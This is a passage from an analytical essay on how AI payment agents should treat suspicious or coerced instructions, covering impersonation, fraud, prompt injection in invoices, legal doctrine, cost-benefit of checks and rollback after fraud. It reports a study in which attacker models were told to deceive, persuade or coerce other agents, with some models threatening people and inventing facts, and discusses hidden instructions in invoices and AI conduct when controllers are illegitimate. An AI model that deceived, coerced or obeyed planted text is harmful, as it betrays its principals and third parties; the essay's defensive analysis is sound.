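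A payment agent could use the same asymmetry. If someone claiming to be the firm's accountant asks the agent to hold a £20,000 transfer until tomorrow, the agent can hold it and ask the owner, because a false claim would usually only delay the payment by a day. If the agent instead sends the money immediately at that person's request and the claim is false, the owner could lose all £20,000.

Under the constitution, if another AI agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody gave approval. Claude should check important approvals against what else it knows, especially when the action is harmful or irreversible, and be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority. It should treat an email saying that the head of department has already approved a refund the same way, whether a person or a program sent it.

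In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI told the model to assume that messages other than system messages did not come from OpenAI, even if the sender claimed to be OpenAI. These rules help a model reject a stranger who pretends to speak for the company that made it. They help less when the stranger pretends to be the agent's owner, because the owner writes to the agent through an ordinary user account.

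In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent mistook a stranger for its owner because the stranger had copied the owner's Discord name. The agent needed a better identity check, since no ranking of whose instructions take priority could have helped it detect the impersonation.

### When the defect lies in the source

A better identity check would not fix every case, because an owner may give the order herself after being threatened or deceived. Ranking her order against other people's orders does not address this, because the ranking does not account for how she came to give it.

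Ranking could even make the mistake worse. Suppose a supplier emails the agent to say that the new account isn't theirs, but the deceived owner insists on paying into it. An agent trained to put its owner first might dismiss the email because suppliers can't give it orders. That would be wrong, because even though the supplier can't forbid the payment, it knows best which accounts are its own. The agent should pass on the warning and ask the owner whether she still wants to pay.

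Treating third-party text as information is most helpful here, because it lets the agent consider what strangers say without obeying them. Similarly, the police could not give payment orders on Mrs Philipp's account, but their warning gave Barclays a good reason to freeze it.

### When somebody has taken over from the people in charge

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should openly withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that its proper chain of authority has broken down. This could happen if thieves steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone at Anthropic trains it without permission. Even then, Claude should not lie to the people who have taken over, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down.

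The ban on sabotage applies even against thieves, because Claude could be wrong about who the thieves are, or somebody could deceive it with false evidence. An AI system that fought back whenever it judged its controllers illegitimate would be very dangerous when it was mistaken. If it only stops working, a false alarm usually causes a delay at worst.

Mowshowitz reports that under a new section on human oversight in OpenAI's revised Spec, the model should accept correction and shutdown, keep its actions easy to follow, and flag any evidence that someone has compromised its oversight. Flagging works well if an honest person reads the message, but if a thief controls the account that receives it, the message only alerts him that the agent suspects him. Anthropic's instruction to stop helping is more useful in that situation because it doesn't depend on who reads the message.

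The constitution's examples concern control of the model itself, but an agent could reasonably apply the same principle to a smaller case, such as a break-in to a small firm's email. If the agent has strong evidence that a stranger is using its owner's account, it should stop making payments for that account, but it should not try to break into the stranger's computer to get the money back. Nor should it be completely passive, because the owner and the firm's bank may not know about the break-in, and the agent may have an agreed way to tell them.

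### A genuine user who is deceived or threatened

Anthropic's constitution sets no procedure for a real user who has been threatened or deceived into giving an order, but its general advice still helps. Because Claude rarely knows who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would work best across all of them.

Suppose a thousand business owners tell their agents to send £20,000 to a new account immediately. Most are buying equipment or paying a deposit, but a few have been deceived by a fraudster, and perhaps one is being robbed. Refusing them all would be unreasonable because most of the payments are legitimate, but paying immediately would fail the owners who most need help. The best single response is probably the one suggested earlier for robberies, which is to hold the payment and require a second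 approval, as the owner agreed beforehand.

OpenAI's rules come closer to addressing the problem of a deceived user. If a user might not endorse her request on reflection, the model should check with her and consider how she might respond to relevant information or a consequence she has overlooked. But the rules, as quoted by Mowshowitz, forbid the model to treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

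In *Philipp*, Lord Leggatt left open the similar question of what a bank should do if its customer hears a warning about fraud and rejects it. OpenAI's approach seems to be for the model to explain the danger clearly and then normally leave the decision to the user. An agent following that approach would have warned Mrs Philipp about the "safe account" story but might well have sent the money anyway if she had insisted. A delay she had agreed to in advance would have protected her better, since she could have chosen it while nobody was lying to her.

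The reflection test is much less suitable for a threatened owner, because she has already reflected. She wants to keep her money, but while the robber is there she wants the payment to go through even more, because she fears what he will do if it doesn't.

It is also unclear where duress fits in OpenAI's list of risks. Mowshowitz gives the new categories as manipulation by third parties, failures originating with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. A robber is a third party, but the model receives only the user's request to send £20,000, which is not harmful on its face.

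Another weakness is that users can switch off many of these protections. Constantin reports that most of the Spec's rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. A robber can therefore force the owner to tell the agent to stop asking, unless someone else must also approve the change.

Both documents also put great weight on honesty, which would make it hard to use these models to build an agent that shows a robber a false payment confirmation.

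### How models respond to pressure from other models

A model might break its developer's rules under pressure. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested how well one AI agent can persuade, deceive or coerce another. They told an attacking agent to use one of these methods and compared the results with runs in which it had no such instruction.

In one test, two agents arranged a meeting for their users. One agent, the attacker, scored 1 if it got its user's preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable time, and 0 for an inconvenient time or no meeting. Six attacking models each faced three target models, and the researchers planned 100 runs for each pair under each method. When the attacker was told to negotiate fairly, it got its user's preferred time in only 2.7% of runs. The other instructions got it that time far more often, but they also caused many negotiations to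 fail.

| What the attacker was told to do | Got its preferred time | Ended without a meeting | Maximum turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 12 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 12 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 8 |

Lying worked best, raising the attacker's average score by almost 0.3. It helped significantly in 15 of the 18 pairings and did not hurt significantly in any. Coercion helped in nine pairings and hurt in seven. More than 98% of coercion runs ended with either the attacker's favourite time or no meeting.

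The negotiations involving coercion had a limit of eight turns instead of 12. Some that ran out of time might have reached an agreement with four more turns, so at most 44.7% would have failed under the longer limit. The difference between coercion and deception may therefore be smaller than it looks.

The outcome also depended heavily on the target. Most of the failed negotiations under persuasion and coercion involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the attacker rejected. Persuasion lowered the attacker's score in five of the six pairings against Sonnet but raised it in seven of the 12 against the other two targets, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini. Sonnet protected its user from a bad meeting time, but often no meeting was scheduled.

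Three other tests were closer to the work of a payment agent because the target had to approve or reject a request under written rules. The attacker wanted approval for a plan that conflicted with a data protection policy, code with a security flaw, or a report that departed from its registered research method.

Across these tests, instructions to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for instructions to persuade and 6 for instructions to coerce. These figures slightly overstate the effect of the tactics, because attackers could keep arguing after a rejection, while runs without such instructions ended at the reviewer's first decision.

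### Threats and lies in the review tests

Smith and colleagues made threats credible by giving the attacker tools that could disrupt the reviewer's work or expose a named person to financial or reputational harm. The reviewer received a system alert when the attacker used one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run and often used the tools that put the named person at risk. The Claude models almost never threatened anyone, and Sonnet refused 95% of its coercion assignments.

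The threats themselves probably achieved little. Kimi threatened the reviewer in 98% of its runs and got approval in 18%. Claude Opus 4.6 got approval just as often with almost no threats, while Gemini and Grok threatened in every run and got it less often. When the reviewer rejected a request after a threat, it identified the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that the threat had no bearing on its decision. It never gave a threat as a reason for approving a request.

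The threats may still have had an effect. People who give in to a bully often find a more respectable reason for doing so, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the attackers' arguments may have given the reviewer such a reason. But 42% of the coercion runs also contained a false claim, so in those runs the false claim, rather than the threat, may have persuaded the reviewer.

The researchers forbade attackers in the persuasion runs from inventing facts, but 57% of those runs in the review tests contained a false statement. Other runs included claims that nobody could check. In the code review, attackers described how the company's network was set up, which they had no way of knowing, and the reviewer repeated these descriptions as fact.

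Probably the most important finding for a payment agent is that a reviewer may recognise and disregard a threat but still accept an unsupported statement that makes the request look safe. A fraudster who writes "our bank has migrated all business accounts this week" is likely to do better than one who writes "pay or else". The agent needs to separate what it has confirmed from what someone has only told it, however technical the explanation sounds.

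### Pressure on the agent and pressure on its owner

Smith and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker argued with the target agent, lied to it or threatened it directly. They did not test attacks in which someone threatens the agent's user into giving it an order. An agent that resists threats from another agent may have no defence against an order its owner sends while being robbed, because her message contains no threat.

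Firmness could also be the wrong response. In the review tests, the model often judged the request on its merits even when a rejection put the named person at risk. That is a good quality in a code reviewer, because one who gives in to threats will receive more of them. But if a robber is holding the owner of a small firm in her office, a personal agent would be wrong to insist that her danger has no bearing on a £500 payment, because she would gladly lose the money to get him out of the building.

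There are other reasons not to apply these results too directly. Smith and colleagues admit that the attackers had unusually powerful tools, which would be unrealistic in a well-designed review system. The researchers also did not control for whether models realised they were being tested. Models that did might behave better than usual, or take more risks because they expected no real consequences.

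### What injection tests can measure

Developers test prompt injection much more directly, by planting instructions in material that an agent reads and counting how often the agent follows them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already score so well on the commonly used tests that the tests no longer reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained another model, GPT-Red, to search for new attacks so that the company could fix weaknesses before releasing its models widely.

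A high score on an old test is encouraging, but real attackers can keep changing their text until one version works. Testing with an automated attacker that does the same gives a better idea of how the model would cope. The result depends on what tools the agent has, how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as success. An agent that ignores hidden commands may still fail a test with fraudulent bank details that look ordinary.

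Tests of the developers' own rules face a different difficulty, which is that some cases are hard to grade. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a suite that OpenAI built to measure how well models follow the Spec. A model's response to changed bank details is fairly easy to grade, because under the Spec the model should ask. Its response when a frightened owner confirms the payment is much harder to grade, because people reasonably disagree about whether the agent should then pay, wait or call someone.

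A useful test would begin with an order that looks valid. An agent told to pay three invoices might pay the first and then read a message from the supplier saying that the account belongs to a thief. The testers could record whether the agent stopped before the second payment, whom it told, and whether it tried to reverse the first payment without asking. They could also vary how reliable the warning was, because an agent that stops for every anonymous email would be almost as easy to abuse as one that ignores every warning.

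## When an agent should comply, check or refuse

Testers need to decide what an agent should do with a suspicious instruction before they can grade its response. The law offers several answers, because courts, regulators and banks disagree about when a defective instruction remains valid, who must notice the defect and who pays for it.

| What went wrong | Does the instruction or deal stand? | Who has to notice? | Who usually bears the loss? |
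|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seizes a woman's hand and signs with it | No | Nobody; it fails anyway | Whoever relied on the signature |
| A man's threat makes his sister sell a field to an honest neighbour | Yes, in America and England | The neighbour | The sister |
| A husband pressures his wife to guarantee his debts | Yes, if the bank made sure she had advice | The bank, every time | The wife, or the bank if it skipped the steps |
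| An impostor signs for a car in another man's name | No | Nobody; it fails anyway | The honest buyer he sells it to |
| A fraudster deceives a customer into ordering a bank transfer | Yes | The customer | The customer, unless a refund scheme applies |
| A company's chairman orders a payment to rob it | Not if the bank had reason to check | The bank, once something looks wrong | The bank if it ignored the signs, otherwise the company |
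| A robber forces an American to withdraw cash from a machine | No | The customer, who must report it | The bank, apart from a limited sum |
| A thief orders a wire with an American firm's stolen codes | Often | The bank, but only by following the agreed checks | Often the firm |
| A stranger steers a chatbot into posting a payment order | Nobody clearly gave one | The bot that pays | The wallet, less whatever comes back |
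| A forged invoice fools a British firm's AI agent | Unsettled | The agent | Possibly the firm |

Three big American banks have warned that customers could be liable for their own AI agents' mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that the biggest banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the customer owes nothing if a bank employee makes a wrong or fraudulent transfer. The comment mentions only employees, though it would be natural to treat the bank's own AI assistant the same way.

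### Why force and deception get different treatment

American consumer rules entitle people to a refund if a robber forces them to withdraw money from a cash machine, but generally not if they are tricked into sending a deposit to a fake landlord. Britain's newest refund scheme, by contrast, covers people who were tricked into paying but is poorly suited to those who were threatened.

German law draws the distinction explicitly. Under section 123 of the civil code, the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, a person deceived by an outsider can cancel a deal only if the other side knew of the deception or ought to have known. The code sets no such limit for threats. In Germany, the sister could therefore take her field back even from a neighbour who knew nothing of the threat.

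In *Duress and Undue Influence in English and German Contract Law*, Hadjiani (2002) traces this rule to an official draft of 1888. Its drafters thought that people could protect themselves against fraud more easily than against threats. They were also thinking of times of unrest, when one person might threaten somebody for the benefit of many others and the victim could hardly prove that each of them had known about the threat.

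The drafters' point about self-protection is fair to someone who buys a van without having a mechanic look at it, but less fair to the Philipps, since one of the calls to Dr Philipp's mobile appeared to come from the National Crime Agency. AI agents may strengthen the drafters' argument. A firm can easily protect itself against some lies by having software compare every new account number with the old one, while no amount of care by the owner will stop a man with a knife. But that is a reason to expect more vigilance from the agent rather than the owner.

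The objection that refunds make customers careless also applies only to deception, because nobody seriously expects refunds to make people careless about being robbed. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) records that many firms thought the risk of carelessness was greatest if only gross negligence counted against the customer.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2023) responded by limiting gross negligence to four failures. A customer can lose her refund by disregarding the bank's warnings, reporting the fraud late, ignoring requests for information or refusing to involve the police. Only the first concerns what she did before she paid. She doesn't have to detect the fraud herself, but she should heed the bank if it warns her.

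An agent deciding whether to act has a different reason to distinguish fraud from coercion. A deceived owner would probably change her mind if she learned the truth, so the agent can help by finding it out and telling her. That wouldn't help a threatened owner, because she already knows the truth.

### What a check is worth

An agent that has doubts can compare the cost of a check with the loss it would probably prevent. The comparison needs five quantities:

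- p is the chance that the authorization is defective, given everything the agent has seen.
- L is the loss if the agent acts on a defective authorization.
- r is the share of that loss the principal would recover.
- m is the chance that the check misses the defect.
- c is the cost of checking, including any delay.

If the agent complies without checking, it loses p(1 − r)L on average. If it checks, it pays c every time and still loses pm(1 − r)L, because some defects get past the check. Checking therefore beats complying when:

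c < p(1 − m)(1 − r)L

In the invoice case, assume the following figures. The agent notices the new account number and puts the chance of fraud at 2%. A fraud would lose the firm £900, made up of the £840 payment and £60 of staff time, and the firm would recover 30% of it. A phone call to the supplier would miss 20% of frauds, perhaps because somebody in the supplier's office confirms the change without checking. The call would then save an average of 2% × 80% × 70% × £900, or about £10. If it takes up £3 of somebody's time, the agent should arrange it.

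Suppose the thief has already convinced the owner that the new account is genuine, and the agent asks her instead of the supplier. She will nearly always say yes, so m rises to 90% and asking her is worth only about £1.26. It costs £3, the same as asking the supplier, so it is no longer worth the money.

If an agent counted only the firm's own losses, the rule would also make it careless at other people's expense. If Britain's refund scheme covered the payment, the firm would get £740 back and lose only £160. Calling the supplier would save the firm about £2.56, which is less than the call costs. But the thief would still have £840, and the banks would be paying for most of it. Software could do this sum before paying every invoice, though few people would. An agent should therefore subtract from the loss only money that is likely to be recovered from the thief.

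The loss can also be larger than one invoice. If the agent saves the new account number and pays £840 to it every month, the thief may collect three payments before the supplier complains. The same phone call would then be worth about £29.

An agent needs stronger evidence of fraud to refuse outright than to check. Suppose the owner has left the decision to the agent, and wrongly withholding a payment costs the firm £50 in late fees and goodwill. At a 2% chance of fraud, refusing loses £49 on average, because 98% of these requests are genuine. Paying without a check loses £12.60, and calling the supplier first loses £5.52, including the cost of the call. Refusing loses less than calling only when the chance of fraud is above about 27%. If no useful check is available, refusing loses less than paying when the chance is above about 7%.

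These averages work well enough for small, frequent payments, but they are a poor guide to a £20,000 transfer that could close the firm. The owner might sensibly pay for a check on that transfer even if such checks cost more than they save on average.

### How far a warning sign should move the agent

A request can show a strong warning sign of fraud and still probably be genuine. Suppose one payment request in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a certain sign appears in half of fraudulent requests but only 1% of genuine ones, making it 50 times more likely in a fraudulent request. Out of a million requests, the sign would appear in 50 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 9,999 of the genuine ones. A request with the sign would therefore have about a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent.

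At 0.5%, the £3 phone call is no longer worth making, because calling about all 10,049 requests would cost roughly £30,000 and save roughly £25,000. For the probability of fraud to reach the 2% in the invoice example from the same starting point, the sign would have to be about 200 times as common in fraud as in genuine requests.

Even when the case for a phone call is weak, the agent may have good reason to look further, especially if doing so takes almost no effort. It could check whether the supplier had ever used that email address before. If an unfamiliar address were also 50 times more likely in a fraudulent request than in a genuine one, and the two signs were independent, the chance of fraud would rise to 20% and the call would be worth about £100. In practice, such signs often occur together for innocent reasons. For example, a supplier that another company has just bought may change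 its bank and its email address in the same week.

A small firm can't work out the starting figure from its own records. If it pays 300 invoices a year and one in 10,000 is fraudulent, it will see one about every 33 years. The figure has to come from an organization that sees many firms' payments, such as a bank or the agent's developer.

### Matching the check to the defect

A check is likely to fail if it relies on something the wrongdoer controls. An impostor inside the owner's account will receive and answer any question the agent sends there. The agent should contact the owner through a second channel it already knew about, such as the phone number in last year's records, and never through a number in the suspicious message. If the bookkeeper is the suspect, the agent should ask the owner instead of him.

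Asking a deceived owner to confirm her instruction doesn't protect her if she still believes the fraudster, which is why Barclays' confirmation calls to Mrs Philipp failed. The agent has to tell her something she doesn't know, such as that the name on the account isn't her supplier's. If it has no new information, it should try to get some from a person the fraudster hasn't reached.

While a robber is in the room with the owner, he controls what she says, so it is useless for the agent to question her. The agent should get approval for the payment from another person who is out of his reach, or delay the payment long enough for him to leave.

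Text hidden in an invoice affects only what the agent reads. Nobody has fooled the owner, so she is a good person to ask, as long as the agent shows her the new account number and where it came from. If it only asks whether to pay the invoice as usual, she will probably say yes without knowing that the account has changed.

The agent often won't know which defect it is dealing with, but one call to the supplier's old number would expose the false account whether it came from an impostor, the bookkeeper, a deceived owner, hidden text or a robber. The call wouldn't reveal that the robber was standing beside the owner, which ought to change how the agent replies to her.

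### When refusing puts the principal in danger

For most payments, a check takes a few minutes of somebody's time. But if a robber is beside the owner and sees a message on her screen showing that the agent is suspicious, he may beat her. Comparing account numbers in the background carries no such risk, so the agent should do its silent checks first. Any question that appears on her screen should use the same neutral words as for every other large payment.

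Lord Leggatt quotes the judge's example in *Ryan*, the Australian case on what a principal would want if she knew the facts. A paymaster has orders to take the week's wages to the pay office, but learns on the way that armed robbers have occupied it. He would be acting unreasonably if he delivered the money. That is surely right, but he can stay outside. If the robbers were holding his employer inside and demanding the wages, she might very much want him to hand them over.

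Philosophers disagree about whether consent is valid when a third party has forced someone to give it. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, argues that it is invalid if the threat is illegitimate and strong enough to control the person's choice. However, he adds that knowing the consent is invalid does not settle what the recipient should do. Suppose a robber forces an agent's owner to tell it to send him £500. The agent might conclude that she has not freely chosen to pay and still be right to send the money, because refusing would make her no freer and would take away one way of getting rid of him.

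A threat does not invalidate everything the victim does in response to it. In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Enoch (2024) takes it for granted that when a threatened man hires a bodyguard, the man's consent is valid and the bodyguard may keep the fee. Similarly, if a woman tells her agent to spend £600 on new locks because a former partner is threatening her, her fear gives the agent no reason to question the order.

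Courts also judge each agreement separately. In a ruling published by the Vermont Judiciary, a judge enforced a repair contract that both sides had signed freely but refused to enforce a later change to it, partly because of duress. An agent that learns of a threat should likewise work out which instructions resulted from it, rather than suspend everything its owner has arranged.

Pressure from circumstances is an even weaker reason to refuse. Paul and Alice Leffmann, a German Jewish couple who had fled to Fascist Italy, sold a Picasso in 1938 to pay for their escape. They first turned down an offer that would have left them $12,000, then accepted it as the persecution grew worse. A relative later sued the Metropolitan Museum of Art, which had received the painting as a gift. A New York judge dismissed her claim in 2018 because it did not describe duress as New York law defines it, in a ruling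 reproduced in Open Casebook's *Defenses Against Contractual Liability*.

Whoever deserves the painting now, an agent handling the sale in 1938 should have looked for a better price and, if it found none, gone through with the sale. The couple had very little choice, but that was no reason to refuse, because they needed the money to get out.

### The case against suspicious agents

Barclays' terms told customers that if they authorised a payment and their details were secure, "we have to assume it was a payment you wanted to make". Most adults want their bank to treat them this way, though it sounds cold after what happened to Mrs Philipp. A woman who sends £5,000 to a brother who gambles should not have to explain her decision to her software.

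An agent can respect this by questioning facts but not its owner's aims. It should tell her if the account doesn't belong to her brother, but keep quiet about his gambling. The distinction is harder to make when a stranger promises her a return of 30% a month. That promise is a factual claim and almost certainly false, so the agent should tell her that. If she replies that she knows the investment is unlikely to pay off and can afford to lose the money, the agent doesn't need to object further.

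A more practical objection is that delays fall mostly on honest people. In the example with the warning sign, about 199 of every 200 suspicious requests were genuine. Most of those people would lose only a little time, but someone whose deposit arrives late could lose the flat she was trying to rent.

Suspicion may also fall unfairly on certain groups. FINTRAIL's *Implications of the new regime* warns that refund rules could lead banks to drop customers who are more likely to fall for scams, such as older people and those less used to technology. The British scheme may increase this risk because it protects vulnerable customers more generously, which makes them more expensive to serve.

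An AI agent could discriminate less visibly by assuming that fraud is more likely whenever its owner is old. A 78-year-old woman would then have to justify payments that her daughter could make without being questioned. Even if the assumption were accurate, most of the extra questions would go to people who weren't being defrauded. It seems fairer to rely on features of the payment, such as a changed account number. This will miss some frauds that the owner's age might have helped to catch, but older owners who want more questions can ask for them.

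Perhaps the strongest objection is that detecting coercion or fraud could require monitoring. To judge whether its owner was frightened, an agent might have to analyse her voice, read her private messages or watch her through a camera. To notice the fraud on the Philipps while it was happening, it would have had to listen to their phone calls, much as the fraudster did. Records of this kind could also endanger an owner, for instance if a violent partner had access to her devices.

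### Limits the principal sets in advance

The best answer to these objections is to let the principal decide beforehand how suspicious her agent should be. Lord Leggatt accepted that a bank and its customer could agree that the bank would not carry out any order it believed someone had tricked her into giving. A business owner can make a similar arrangement with her AI agent at a time when nobody is deceiving or threatening her.

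She might let the agent pay known accounts without asking, require a call to the supplier whenever an account number changes, and require a second person to approve large payments to new accounts. These rules depend on the amount and the account, so the agent doesn't need to know her age or listen to her voice. They will still delay some honest payments, but she will know about the delays and can plan around them.

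Advance limits are also paternalistic, since they let the owner's earlier decision overrule her later one. A limit she can cancel with one message gives little protection, but one she can't cancel may stop her paying for an urgent expense she didn't foresee. A reasonable compromise is to let her tighten a limit immediately but make her wait a day, or get a second person's agreement, before she loosens it. She should also keep some money outside the agent's control for emergencies.

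Many owners will never set any limits, so the developer's default settings will apply. Developers have some reason to make these lax, because owners notice every unnecessary question but may never notice a fraud that the agent prevented. Owners may also have to bear the losses from fraud under their banks' terms. At the least, the check on changed account numbers should be on by default, since it takes little effort and rarely interrupts anyone.

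Sometimes the agent will learn something that no limit covers, such as a police warning about the account its owner has told it to pay. It should tell her about it and wait for her answer. If she still wants to pay, the agent should normally do so. Without permission to overrule her, it should refuse only if it has strong evidence that the order isn't really hers, or if the payment would be illegal.

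Under this rule, some deceived owners will lose their money despite a clear warning, unless they had already given the agent the power to refuse.

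## What to do once the coercion or fraud is discovered

Ten days after an AI agent pays £840 to a thief's account, the real supplier writes to ask for its money. By then the agent has also saved the thief's account number in the firm's supplier record and emailed the number to the firm's outside accountant, who pays some of the larger bills. A second payment of £840 to the same account is scheduled for the next morning.

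The agent should first stop tomorrow's payment, because that is the one loss it can still prevent entirely. It should then save the evidence, tell the owner, and find out what else it did because of the false number. It should ask the bank to recall the money without waiting to finish these steps, but most of the other corrections can come afterward.

### Stopping unfinished work

Cancelling tomorrow's payment and blocking the account number will stop the immediate danger. Unrelated payments, such as wages, can go ahead.

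*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats pausing an agent, referring a decision to a person and rolling back completed actions as separate controls. Rollback requires the most software support because it needs a saved earlier state and a way to reverse each action. A pause needs neither, so the agent can pause while it is still working out what happened.

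Sometimes the agent can't tell whether an action has finished. It may send a payment order and lose its connection before the bank replies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that blindly retrying in this situation creates a duplicate. The agent should ask the bank what happened before it sends anything again. If it tries to cancel a payment, it should not tell the owner that the payment has stopped until the bank confirms it.

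Other agents may be using the false number. Suppose the payment agent has given a second AI agent access to the supplier record so that it can request missing paperwork. The American Law Institute calls the second agent a subagent and says the agent that appointed it is responsible to the principal for its conduct. A revocation takes effect only once an agent has notice of it, so the second agent may keep working if the order reaches only the first.

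The second agent may also hold its own access token, a digital pass that can keep working after the owner changes her password. The payment agent should keep a list of every token it hands out so it or the owner can cancel them all. A token, like a signed mandate, can still look valid after the owner has changed her mind, so a safer design checks her permission again at the moment of payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system that rejects out-of-date requests in this way.

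### Saving the evidence

The agent should save the invoice, the accompanying email, the owner's instructions, the result of each check it made and the time of each action it took. The bank needs the transaction details to find the money, and the owner may need the rest to show what she did and did not authorize. One copy should be stored where the agent can't alter it, because if the invoice contained hidden instructions, a later one could contain instructions to delete the agent's records.

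Keeping an invoice with hidden text in the agent's working memory is also dangerous, because the agent may reread the text and follow it again. People should be able to open the saved copy, but the agent shouldn't consult it while doing other work.

Good records make it much easier to find what depended on the bad instruction. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every external action to the records that justified it. If the payment and the email to the accountant are both linked to the forged invoice, the agent can find them in seconds instead of searching ten days of work for anything that used the number.

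### Telling the owner and everyone relying on her

*Liability Of Principal To Third Parties Part 3*, a chapter from an old legal treatise, describes an agent's duty to tell the principal every material fact it learns about the business it handles. The law generally presumes that the agent has done this, so it treats the principal as knowing what the agent knows. If courts extended this rule to software, an owner whose AI agent discovered a theft on Monday but didn't tell her until Friday might be treated as having known since Monday. She could then lose money if a refund depended on prompt reporting.

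Under the American Law Institute's standard, an agent that wants its principal to excuse disloyal conduct must disclose the material facts it knows or should know, unless the principal already knows them or doesn't want to. The same standard suits a report of fraud. The owner needs to know that £840 went to an account the supplier doesn't recognise, that the agent has cancelled a second payment, and that the accountant has the false account number too. If the agent noticed the changed number at the time and paid anyway, it should admit that as well. Reporting only that "there was a problem with a supplier payment" would be true but would leave out nearly everything the owner needs.

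How the agent warns the owner is as important as what it tells her. If the thief is reading her email, a warning sent there could prompt him to move the money, so the agent should use a phone number or app that she set up before the fraud. If someone threatened her, he may still have her phone or live with her, so the agent should first contact the person she chose in advance for emergencies. It should leave any decision about undoing the payment until she can answer freely.

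Outsiders may also need a warning. Suppose a stranger poses as a firm's buyer and orders ten laptops on credit from a shop. The firm's owner learns about the order on Tuesday and says nothing, and on Thursday the shop delivers the laptops to the thief. Under the American Law Institute's rules, she may be liable even though she never appointed him, if she knew that the shop believed him and might act on that belief, and took no reasonable steps to tell it. Calling the shop on Tuesday would probably have protected both the firm and the shop.

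### How software undoes an act

Database engineers have had a standard way to undo long tasks since 1987, when Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published *Sagas*. A saga is a task divided into short steps, each of which takes effect immediately. For each step, the programmer writes a compensating transaction that cancels its effect. If a travel system books a flight and a hotel but can't get a hire car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

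In symbols, call the steps T₁, T₂ and so on, and their compensations C₁, C₂ and so on. A saga that has completed j steps and then fails runs as:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Cancelling the booking doesn't undo all its effects. The airline may charge a cancellation fee, and someone who wanted the last seat may have already booked with another airline.

Researchers have begun to adapt the idea to AI agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM prepares the compensating acts when it plans a task, and another called STRATUS lists its actions so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse them. *POLAR* itself works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so that a person can inspect them before approving. This could be useful for payments, because an owner who sees that the only recovery step is "ask the recipient's bank to return the money" may check the account number more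 carefully.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs an agent's acts and reverses the dependent ones first. That order makes sense for the flight and the hotel, but an agent shouldn't follow it strictly in the invoice case. The payment depended on the false supplier record, so the agent would try to recover the money before correcting the record, and other payments could go to the thief in the meantime. The agent should block the false number immediately.

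*RAC* also responds to errors. When an action fails, it may retry, then look for an alternative, and it rolls back only if those attempts fail. But a payment to a thief produces no error message, because the payment itself succeeds. If the bank blocks the payment as suspicious, the agent should not look for another way to send it.

The agent's three acts in the invoice case differ greatly in how easily they can be undone. The supplier record belongs to the firm, so the agent can put the old account number back once the supplier confirms that it is still correct. It should change only that number, because restoring the whole record would also erase the supplier's new phone number, which was saved the same week and may be genuine.

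The agent can't reliably unsend its email to the accountant. It can send a correction, but the accountant may already have copied the number into his own system or used it to pay a £6,000 bill. The correction should therefore ask whether he has used the number, and the agent should follow up until he answers.

The payment is the hardest of the three to undo because the money is now in an account the thief controls at another bank. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Planarian, which records a compensating act for every change an agent makes to an outside system. This works only if the compensating act exists and succeeds, and software can't make the thief's bank return the £840. Even if the money comes back, the real supplier still hasn't been paid, and paying that bill is a separate decision for the owner.

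Restoring the agent from a backup can make things worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions ACRFence, a defence against attacks that exploit such restores to repeat an old action or revive withdrawn authority. A backup from before the fraud contains no record of the £840 payment, so the restored agent might find the forged invoice and pay it again. It might also try to use a token that the owner has since cancelled. To prevent this, before acting, the agent should check the bank's current list of payments and the permissions the owner currently grants it.

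*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) proposes returning an agent to an earlier state while keeping reusable knowledge from the failed attempt. After an invoice fraud, the most useful knowledge to keep is the thief's account number.

Rollback tools are still uncommon. Only 27 of the 435 works covered by *Always-On Agents* offered any way to roll back. The survey found none that measured how well an agent could reverse its external actions after its authority had lapsed, as it often has by the time someone discovers a fraud.

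### How often the money comes back

A team at IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, asks banks to freeze stolen money before thieves can move it. In 2025, the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted thefts and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a rate of 61% for transfers within the United States. Together, these figures imply a rate of about 52% for transfers abroad.

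An ordinary victim is unlikely to do this well. The cases averaged about $300,000 each, and the team contacts the recipient's bank only if a case meets certain criteria. The money it froze equals about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to IC3 that year. Freezing money also doesn't guarantee that a victim gets it back, since several victims may have paid into the same account.

The FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence", and its cases support this, although it doesn't report success rates by the hour. In August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a fraudster posing as their lawyers. They told their bank, and their lawyers tried but failed to reach the recipient's bank. When the FBI's team stepped in, the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

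A prompt report can also protect other people. In March 2025, a Missouri house buyer sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the team got it frozen. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the recipient's bank questioned the transfer, and the sending bank recalled it.

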